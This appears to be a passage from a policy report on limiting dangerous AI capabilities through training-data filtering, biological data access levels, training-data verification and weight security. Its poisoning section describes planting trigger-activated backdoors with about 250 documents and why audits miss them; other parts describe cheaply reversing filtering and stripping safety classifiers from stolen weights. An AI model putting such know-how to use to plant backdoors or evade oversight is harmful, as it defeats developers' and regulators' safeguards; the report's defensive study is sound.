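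One study compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Useful knowledge can be scattered through documents about something else. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, even though its developers meant to train it only on English. Removing every page with a French phrase would have discarded a lot of good English that removing only the phrases would have kept.

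Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much less compute an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. At the largest model size, it needed 1/7,000 of the compute to match a model trained with token filtering, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. Both gaps grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering did little harm in other subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

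*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. The paper offers a plausible explanation. A small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model also learns the details of each subject, which it can't do if those details are missing from its training data.

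The results on tamper resistance are less consistent. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. But undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues reported over circuit breaking. The teams removed data on different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical.

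Labelling errors are a bigger practical problem. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a few made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious, but this also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' work caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

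The trend with size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filters miss. The filtering experiments all used models far from the frontier. Each 6.9-billion-weight model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, 1/440 of the EU's compute threshold.

### Viruses and protein models

Biological AI models are a more direct test because they could help design parts of a virus, rather than just describe one. Their developers also usually publish the weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain.

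The team defined six sets of proteins to exclude, each contained in the one before it:

| Tier | Proteins in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | All viruses, plus closely related proteins from other organisms |
| 1 | All viruses |
| 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants |
| 3 | Viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | Viral pathogens of particular concern |
| 5 | Influenza A |

They trained models without the proteins in tiers 0 to 3 and used the narrower tiers only for testing. At the largest size, they trained one model on unfiltered data and others using the two broadest filters.

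Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, and the effect grew with model size. At 3 billion weights, removing tier 1 lowered the correlation between the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory measurements by 0.124. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering also made the models slightly worse at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch each other, and slightly better at predicting this for other proteins.

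However, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the tier 1 model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. For the family that includes influenza, the filter barely changed predictions about mutations. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viruses, so there may have been little ability to lose. A regulator looking only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter protected against influenza.

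In a model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest (4.8% of the collection against 0.11%), but had only about 1.6 times the effect on viral sequences. A narrow filter therefore achieves much of the effect while removing very little data, at least for the families it covers.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model this took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the team priced at $47 to $79. Pretraining had used 315 billion tokens:

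6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

Recovery therefore took only about 0.25% to 0.4% of the original compute. At the same prices, pretraining would have cost about $19,000. Smaller models cost even less to restore, and the smallest had recovered by the team's first check. Recovery slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins but improved performance on viral ones by much more.

The cost rose with model size, and the team thinks it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that larger models took a smaller share of their original training to restore. One likely reason for the difference is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Either way, the cost would have to rise far above $79 to deter a serious attacker.

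Developers already rely on this safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, and that the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The exclusion made ESM3 much worse at predicting viral mutations. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's missing abilities by fine-tuning it, but it is unclear how much of the lost ability they recovered because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

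### Why the strength of a filter depends on scarcity

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as unusually hard to undo, whereas Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. Their results are more compatible than these conclusions suggest, because computing was cheap in both cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. The two cases differ mainly in how hard it would be to get the removed data.

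| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removed data | Text related to biological threats | Viral proteins |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
| Fine-tuning | Up to about 300 million tokens, or 0.06% of the original training | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.25% to 0.4% |
| Computing cost | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Obtaining the data | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars and expert help | Mostly free from public databases |

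Restoring the protein models took more work, relative to their original training, than the largest attack on the language models. The protein models look less secure because anyone can download the proteins, whereas an attacker on the language models would need a large collection of good technical text on biological threats. The datasets and tests in the WMDP project, which O'Brien and colleagues used, cost more than $200,000 to create and were designed to be fairly harmless. A collection that taught dangerous methods would probably be harder to assemble.

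How well filtering works depends on how hard the removed data is to get elsewhere. Leaving measurements out of a model's training could be a lasting safeguard if a laboratory holds the only copy. But if they are in a public database, leaving them out mainly stops people who don't know how to fine-tune a model. Legal limits on access to pathogen data could make more of it scarce, which would make filtering more useful.

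One result from the protein models supports removing dangerous data. The models needed data from a viral family to predict it well, and training on other families usually didn't make up for its absence. But training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone restored part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations. At 650 million weights, recovering predictive ability for pathogens of particular concern also took less than half as much compute as for the group of viruses that took the most.

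Removing dangerous data also helps only while the data and the models trained on it stay scarce. One well-funded group could collect the data, use it to restore a filtered model's dangerous capabilities and publish the new weights, and nobody else would have to repeat the work. Filtering one open-weight model does little good if a similar unfiltered model is available.

### Information supplied at run time

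Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a user can still give it new material by pasting a paper into a conversation or connecting the model to a search engine or a private database. Gupta and colleagues included such material in their definition of data for this reason. A rule that covered only training would not apply to it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. The models performed poorly without the abstracts, but when given the abstract containing the answer, they did well, much like the unfiltered model. They could still understand facts they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking worked better here because it interfered with the model's ability to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

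This is less worrying if the user could have found and read the document with a search tool, because a model that repeats it may then add little, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. That argument works best for simple facts. A capable model could compare fifty papers, explain the difficult parts and identify where their methods conflict, which would save a novice a lot of time. The answers to the test questions in *Deep Ignorance* were obvious from a single abstract, so the tests didn't measure this kind of help.

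The problem is also easier to manage in a hosted service, because the operator controls the search tool and can block certain sources or limit them to approved users. Someone running downloaded weights can connect them to anything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dual-use knowledge, then connect it to a specialist database when a trusted scientist needs that knowledge.

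Protein models may have a similar weakness. Some look up related proteins while making a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues expect that filtering could be less effective for these models, but they didn't test any.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering also removes knowledge for all users, including vaccine researchers who need virology. A developer could train two models, one filtered and one unfiltered, but at the frontier that would be extremely expensive.

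Some researchers have instead tried to put dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the weights for it. When the model trains on a document labelled as biology, only those weights change. When it trains on a document labelled as safe, they are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

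The team tested the method on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for an unlearning method and 85 to 92 million for two versions of data filtering. Reaching the same level of general knowledge took about 6% more compute.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. With filtering, if the classifier misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With separate weights, once the model has begun to store biology in one place, unlabelled biology articles mostly change those same weights. The team found this effect in small models with up to 64 million weights, and it was stronger in the larger ones.

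Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They trained a model with a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces every combination. When all the training data was labelled, removing a module worked about as well as filtering and took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models. An unlearning method that looked effective at first mostly failed after fine-tuning.

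They also removed half of the labels. On the removed subjects, the model trained on filtered data then performed as well as an ordinary model given 85% of the full training compute. The model with removable modules performed only as well as one given 60%, so the modules were much better at containing unlabelled material.

A company could use this approach to offer virology only to approved laboratories. It would have to delete the module before publishing the weights, since anyone who has the module can use it. The attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data or compute would partly restore the missing knowledge, as it does after filtering. They haven't tested how instruction training affects the separation. They measured how well a model predicts text, which doesn't establish that it would be a useful and safe assistant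 with the module switched off.

### Cyber capability and ordinary programming

Weapons-related biology is a fairly good target for filtering because much of it consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking depends more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand code, work out what happens in unusual circumstances and test its ideas, much as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug.

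The most important recent evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but didn't release publicly, partly because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. They followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

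Anthropic's account makes filtering training data look doubtful as the only safeguard. If better programming and reasoning were enough to produce much of the ability, removing hacking manuals would leave the main cause in place. But the account doesn't prove that filtering would have failed. A developer can include a lot of security writing in the training data without aiming to produce a model that can hack, and nobody has published a version of Mythos trained without that writing.

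Removing the cybersecurity module built by Roland and colleagues worked about as well as filtering out the data, but this doesn't show that the model lost the ability to hack. The module learned from 40 million tokens of research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the shared core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much. The team measured how well the model predicted research papers like these and didn't test whether it could break into computer systems. A model could do badly on that measure and still be good at finding security flaws. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

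*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a method that keeps dangerous knowledge in the model but marks hazardous sentences with a special token during further training. General text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities in the biology experiment, but for cybersecurity the researchers had to add harmless security documents and questions. Without them, the model was likely to refuse legitimate requests, because safe and dangerous material overlap more in cybersecurity than in biology.

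The difference is one of degree, though. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that designing vaccines and making a virus more transmissible rely on shared methods, as do checking a software patch and exploiting a flaw. Removing data is more promising in biology because some of the missing information is specific, hard to obtain and difficult to work out from general knowledge.

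Models can probably also learn cyber skills more easily than biological ones because they can practise them. During reinforcement learning, a computer can immediately check whether the model's code worked, so a model could learn to exploit software without reading any account of how somebody else did it. Checking a biological design usually takes a laboratory and much more time.

Run-time information matters more in cybersecurity too. People publish descriptions of new software flaws every day, and they keep doing so after a model's training has finished. Gupta and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes code to exploit a flaw after reading a description of it. Even if a filter removed every such description from the training data, a user could provide a new one in the prompt.

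Filtering out malware and working attack code might still be worthwhile, especially for small models that can't otherwise produce the techniques. It would offer less protection in a model that can already program well. To remove the underlying skill, a developer would have to leave out much of the ordinary code as well, and the resulting model would be of little use to programmers, who are among its main customers.

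## Could dangerous datasets be tracked and restricted?

Developers currently decide what to filter out of their training data, and filtering works best when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere. Governments could require developers to account for their data and could keep the most hazardous datasets off the open web. Restricting access looks promising for a narrow class of new laboratory measurements on viruses, mainly because few laboratories produce them. It is much less effective for text that anyone can already download.

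### Five controls along the supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues propose five controls, which apply to different holders of data.

Canary tokens are probably the cheapest option. The owner of a web page with dangerous material adds a random string to the page and registers it with a regulator, who passes it privately to developers. Developers must then search their training data for registered strings and drop any document that contains one. If a finished model can reproduce a token, its developer almost certainly trained on the page. The scheme misses copies of the text that lack the string, including any made before the scheme began. The list of strings would also help a malicious developer find dangerous documents.

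Mandatory filtering would require developers to apply a safeguard that is now voluntary. A government safety agency would write the criteria, and auditors would check that developers applied them. Someone with the weights could still fine-tune the model on the removed material or supply it at run time. The agency would also have to decide what counts as harmful, which is difficult. For example, a model may need to see racist text to recognise it.

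Under confidential reporting, data vendors, and developers that spend more than a set amount on training, would tell a government auditor where their data came from, what it contained and how they had filtered it. The reports could include details that public training summaries leave out, such as how much virology a dataset contains. But a developer could lie, and no auditor could check a report by reading 15 trillion tokens. A spending threshold would also exempt most developers of biological AI models, which are cheap to train.

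Security rules would require developers, aggregators and vendors to protect their datasets with encryption, access controls and audits, much as developers protect weights. This makes sense for private collections, which a thief could use to train a similar model, but does little for public data, which anyone can collect again. Attackers can also extract some training data by querying a finished model, and Hausenloy and colleagues found few established defences against this.

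Governments could require data vendors to verify the identity of anyone buying large or sensitive datasets, as banks already do with their customers to prevent money laundering. Vendors would also keep records and disclose the buyers to the government. Buyers could evade these checks by using a front company, splitting one large purchase into several small ones, or avoiding vendors altogether and using free or synthetic data.

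Hausenloy and colleagues would start with canary tokens, then add reporting and identity checks, and require filtering and security only if necessary. This order keeps early costs low, but it suits web text better than hazardous biological data, which nobody can take back if it spreads while the regulator is still gathering evidence.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

More than 100 researchers called for controls on biological data following a meeting held 50 years after the Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed a system of controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in detail. The levels are named after the safety levels of biological laboratories but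 don't correspond to them.

| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with usage logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, physical security keys and hidden watermarks in the data |
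| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, and work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural strains | Advance screening of users, and the strictest monitoring |

The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which are experimental results that link a virus's genes to their effects. What happens in cells and bodies is too complex to predict reliably from the virus's genetic sequence alone. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies the lack of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. Producing such data takes a laboratory, money and expertise, whereas anyone can copy a viral genome from a public database for free.

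The restrictions would cover only new data. Jassi Pannu, senior author on both papers, guessed in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that about 99% of biological data would remain at BDL-0. She thought the strictest levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. Nobody keeps a comprehensive record of this work, especially in private companies, so her guess could be far off.

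The proposal assumes that dangerous models need functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequence data. Laboratory automation could also weaken the case for the proposal by making functional data cheaper to produce.

From BDL-3 upwards, researchers would use a trusted research environment, where they send their code to a secure system that holds the data and only checked results can leave. Researchers already study English health records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. But platforms like it haven't handled large AI training runs, and building one for that purpose would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform for small laboratories. They also concede that some of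 the other security methods are unproven. Watermarks, for example, are hard to preserve when people edit the data.

Researchers who trained a model on highly hazardous data in such an environment could not take the weights out, since otherwise they could publish a model with the capabilities the restrictions are meant to prevent. At its upper levels, this data rule therefore also restricts weights.

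An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, specifying the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong at each level. Lead scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Many existing US biosafety rules bind only laboratories with government grants, but the new rules would also cover private ones. If Congress is slow to act, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, could write a first version of the rules.

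Clear levels could also help developers who already filter voluntarily. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says these developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess. Scientists might benefit too. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026), Judd argues for managed access partly because American biological data sits in separate collections that don't work well together.

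### Public data, outbreaks and other countries

The most basic objection is that nobody can say in advance which data is dangerous. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), it isn't feasible to pick out data points whose removal would prevent risky predictions but preserve related beneficial ones. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data instead, which would probably hinder research. The filters tested on protein models did little harm to predictions about other proteins, but they removed whole groups of viruses. The BDL proposal would let approved researchers use the data, which is a better answer than keeping it out of every model.

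Much of the data is also public. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data would do much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues respond by focusing on data that doesn't exist yet. This is reasonable for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where each new experiment could produce data that no database has. It is a weaker answer for BDL-1, because public databases already hold so many viral genomes that restricting new ones would do little to stop someone from fine-tuning a filtered model.

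The objection about outbreaks is harder to answer. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the levels to a hypothetical January 2020 in which they were already in force. A researcher in China published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such findings to choose vaccine candidates. Much of that work could have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on a pathogen during a significant outbreak, but in January nobody knew how large this one would become. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift them two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

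An exception for the new virus alone might not have been enough. As Pannu recounts in The Cognitive Revolution, vaccine designers knew which protein to target from years of research on the original SARS virus. Under the BDL system, similar research on a future virus's relatives might still be restricted when an outbreak began. A safer design would automatically lift restrictions on the whole virus family when health authorities report an unexplained cluster of cases, and require a decision to restore them. The drawback is that some reports would be false alarms, and whatever laboratories published during them would stay public.

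Finally, other countries may not follow. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Pannu argues that China has as much reason to do so as the United States, because a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state that can't protect its own population from it. She worries instead about terrorists and lone attackers, who are more likely than a government to be put off by a simple access check. According to War on the Rocks, China also regularly imports data from US public repositories, so American restrictions could have some effect abroad even without an agreement. But they might also encourage China to build its own collections and share less.

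### A data control already in US law

The United States already restricts some data for security reasons. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, limits bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and other "countries of concern", and to people and companies linked to them. It aims partly to stop those governments from using Americans' data to spy, blackmail or develop AI.

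The rule defines "bulk" by how many people or devices the data covers over a year: more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 people for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, 1,000 devices for precise locations, and 10,000 people for health or financial records. Companies may not sell such data to the restricted buyers. Companies that meet federal security requirements may give suppliers, employees or investors linked to those countries access to some of it, but not to bulk human genomes. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't exempt it.

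The rule can also apply to a trained model. In one of its examples, a US company has a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. If the company knowingly sells access to the chatbot to its parent company in a country of concern, it may be making a prohibited transfer of the data itself.

The Justice Department's rule is a useful precedent for treating a dataset as a security risk, but it would do almost nothing about biological weapons. Its definition of human genetic data excludes pathogen data found in the same datasets, and its thresholds depend on how many people the data covers rather than how dangerous the data is. A laboratory could send measurements of a dangerous virus abroad without coming under the rule, though other export controls might apply. The department wrote the rule to protect Americans from foreign governments, not to limit access to hazardous knowledge.

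### Controlling the tool instead

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes restricting access to the finished biological tool. The framework, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins interact might be at level 1, and one trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental results might be at level 4.

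Users face stricter checks at each higher level. Anyone can download a level 1 tool. To download a level 2 tool, users need an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At level 3 they must also confirm their identity more thoroughly and give a reason for needing the tool, and at level 4 they need a specific project with documents to support it. For a hosted service, the checks are one level lighter because the operator can monitor use. For example, anyone could use a hosted level 2 tool, but only identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation could use a hosted level 3 tool.

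The main advantage of the NTI approach over data controls is that the developer can assess what the tool does, regardless of the data it learned from. If a model became dangerous by generalising from public sequences, an NTI assessment might detect the danger, but the BDL system would not. The two approaches also overlap, because Carter and Butchello treat new experimental data as a reason to raise a tool's risk level. They note that someone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent, so controlling the weights alone may not be enough.

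However, the NTI framework is voluntary, and every developer of a risky tool has to keep checking users, hosting the service and maintaining it after the original researchers leave, which is difficult for a small university team. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) adds that promotion committees reward openly published code and weights and are unlikely to give the same credit for a controlled release. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that checks on legitimacy can also favour researchers at well-known institutions in rich countries.

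One reason Pannu gives for controlling data instead of models is biology's open culture. Academics routinely share and modify each other's models, and most of that could continue if only a small amount of data were restricted. Data controls seem the better starting point for functional data that few laboratories produce. Models trained on that data still need controls, as do any that become dangerous without it.

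### Checking what a model learned from

Most of these rules need a way to catch a developer who lies about its data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do if it was trained on private or state-controlled datasets.

An inspector could in principle repeat the whole training run and compare the weights. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Even if a developer reported its training run honestly, repeating it would never produce exactly the same weights, because of small differences in how hardware performs calculations.

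Choi and colleagues propose a cheaper approach called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the inspector a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The inspector then makes several checks:

1. **Retraining a few segments.** The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The gap between the two should be small relative to how far the weights moved. If they moved 10 units and the inspector's result is 0.5 units from the developer's, the error is about 5%.
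2. **Looking for fresh memorisation.** A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The inspector can therefore check whether predictions of the declared data improve at the right checkpoint.
3. **Fixing the starting point.** The developer commits in advance to a random seed that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. This makes it much harder to invent a false history that ends in the same weights.

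The memorisation check can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the inspector measures how much the model's predictions improved on unseen text and notes the cutoff for the 10% that improved least. If the developer had trained on none of the declared data, about 10% of it should also fall below that cutoff. If only 4% does, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the declared data (0.04 / 0.10).

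In experiments on small language models, these methods caught every known type of attack that Choi and colleagues considered, and the least compute-intensive checks added only 1.3% to training compute. But the methods offer no mathematical guarantee, and the inspector must see both the data and the weights, which companies and rival governments will be reluctant to allow.

These checks are also poor at catching small changes. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the inspector retrains 10 at random. If the developer falsified 200 segments, the inspector has about an 89% chance of picking at least one falsified segment (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 1%. Retraining would therefore be better at confirming the broad mix of a dataset than at finding a few hazardous documents.

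An inspector also has to rule out training that isn't in the transcript. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that first trains on a private collection, then continues on an approved dataset and declares only the second stage. Checking the initial weights would help expose this, but it wouldn't detect secret fine-tuning after the inspection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a stronger system, in which inspectors obtain logged snapshots of the weights from large training runs and demand a transcript that explains each one. Enforcing a data rule would then depend on monitoring compute, and fine-tuning runs that use little compute could still escape notice.

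### Poisoned data

A developer can report its training data honestly and still have a dangerous dataset, because an attacker may have planted documents in it that teach a model unwanted behaviour. This is called data poisoning. It can give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until someone enters a secret trigger phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents this takes. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

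At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker therefore needs to control only a few hundred pages that a developer will collect, rather than a fixed share of the web.

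Souly and colleagues also tried a more worrying attack than making a model produce gibberish, this time during fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and again the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. The experiments don't show whether 250 documents could plant a complex backdoor in a frontier model, which has far more weights and goes through much more training after pretraining.

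Compute thresholds can't detect a backdoor. The 13-billion-weight models used about 2 × 10²² FLOP whether or not they contained one. Testing the finished weights could also miss it, since the testers wouldn't know the trigger. Random checks of the data would probably miss the poisoned documents too. If documents in the largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, reviewers who read 4,000 of them, as China's standard requires, would have about a 1 in 260 chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

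Provenance records are more useful. If they show who supplied each document and when it changed, a developer can compare versions, distrust sources that anyone can edit, and find everything a suspect website or contractor contributed. Security rules for datasets would help prevent tampering after collection. If investigators discovered a backdoor, a record verified through proof-of-training-data would let them trace its likely source and identify other models trained on the same documents. The proof would not expose the attack by itself, because the developer did train on the poisoned documents.

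## Can unpublished weights be protected from theft and export?

Once training ends, everything a model has learned is in one file, which at first only the developer has. Governments can require the developer to guard that file and anyone sending it abroad to get a licence first. In June 2026 the US government went further and used export law to restrict who could use two models, although none of their customers had received the weights.

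### What a thief gains from the file

Someone who steals a customer's password to a hosted model gains fairly little, because the operator still screens and records each request and can close the account. These controls don't apply to someone who steals the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how an adversary could use the weights to run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competing system.

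Much of the protection against a model's misuse can be separate from its weights, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is safe enough for general use largely because of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. A thief could run the stolen model without the classifiers. The model would still be trained to refuse some requests, but fine-tuning can remove that training's effect.

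The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is about $140 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the chip prices used earlier. Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent AI chips. The developer keeps its own copy after a theft, so it may not notice for some time.

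### Five levels of security

The usual scale for weight security comes from a May 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. The scale has five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
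| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

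SL3 is the first level to include insiders, because an employee may already have access that an outsider would spend months trying to get. The attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between SL3 and SL5. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and developers would need years of work and help from national security agencies to achieve it.

Developers mostly describe their security in terms of goals. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard, close to SL3, meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, a 671-gigabyte file would take almost eight days to copy, which would give staff a chance to notice.

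Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Its 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Neither company claimed that it could withstand a top-priority operation by a major state. This is a large gap because governments worry most about theft by foreign states.

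### Security duties in law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Code of Practice is more specific. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must also keep a register of the devices and locations that hold the weights, restrict and monitor access, and have outsiders test their defences. These requirements amount to roughly SL3. Whether to prepare for foreign intelligence services depends on which other attackers the company expects.

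The code exempts a model if someone can already download the weights of a more capable one. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but it means the duty to protect a model can lapse when another company publishes the weights of a more capable one.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe, in a published framework, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. Under SB 53 as enacted, a theft counts as a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. California could therefore learn of a stolen model only after someone has used it to cause harm.

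### The 2025 export rule on weights

Export controls cover transfers that the developer makes on purpose, such as sending the file to a data centre abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added AI weights to its list of controlled items for the first time. Its rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created a new category, ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

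A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk destinations such as Britain, Japan and Germany if the recipient met certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a worldwide requirement because someone could steal the weights from a poorly secured foreign data centre, even one in a trusted allied country, and immediately copy them and send them anywhere.

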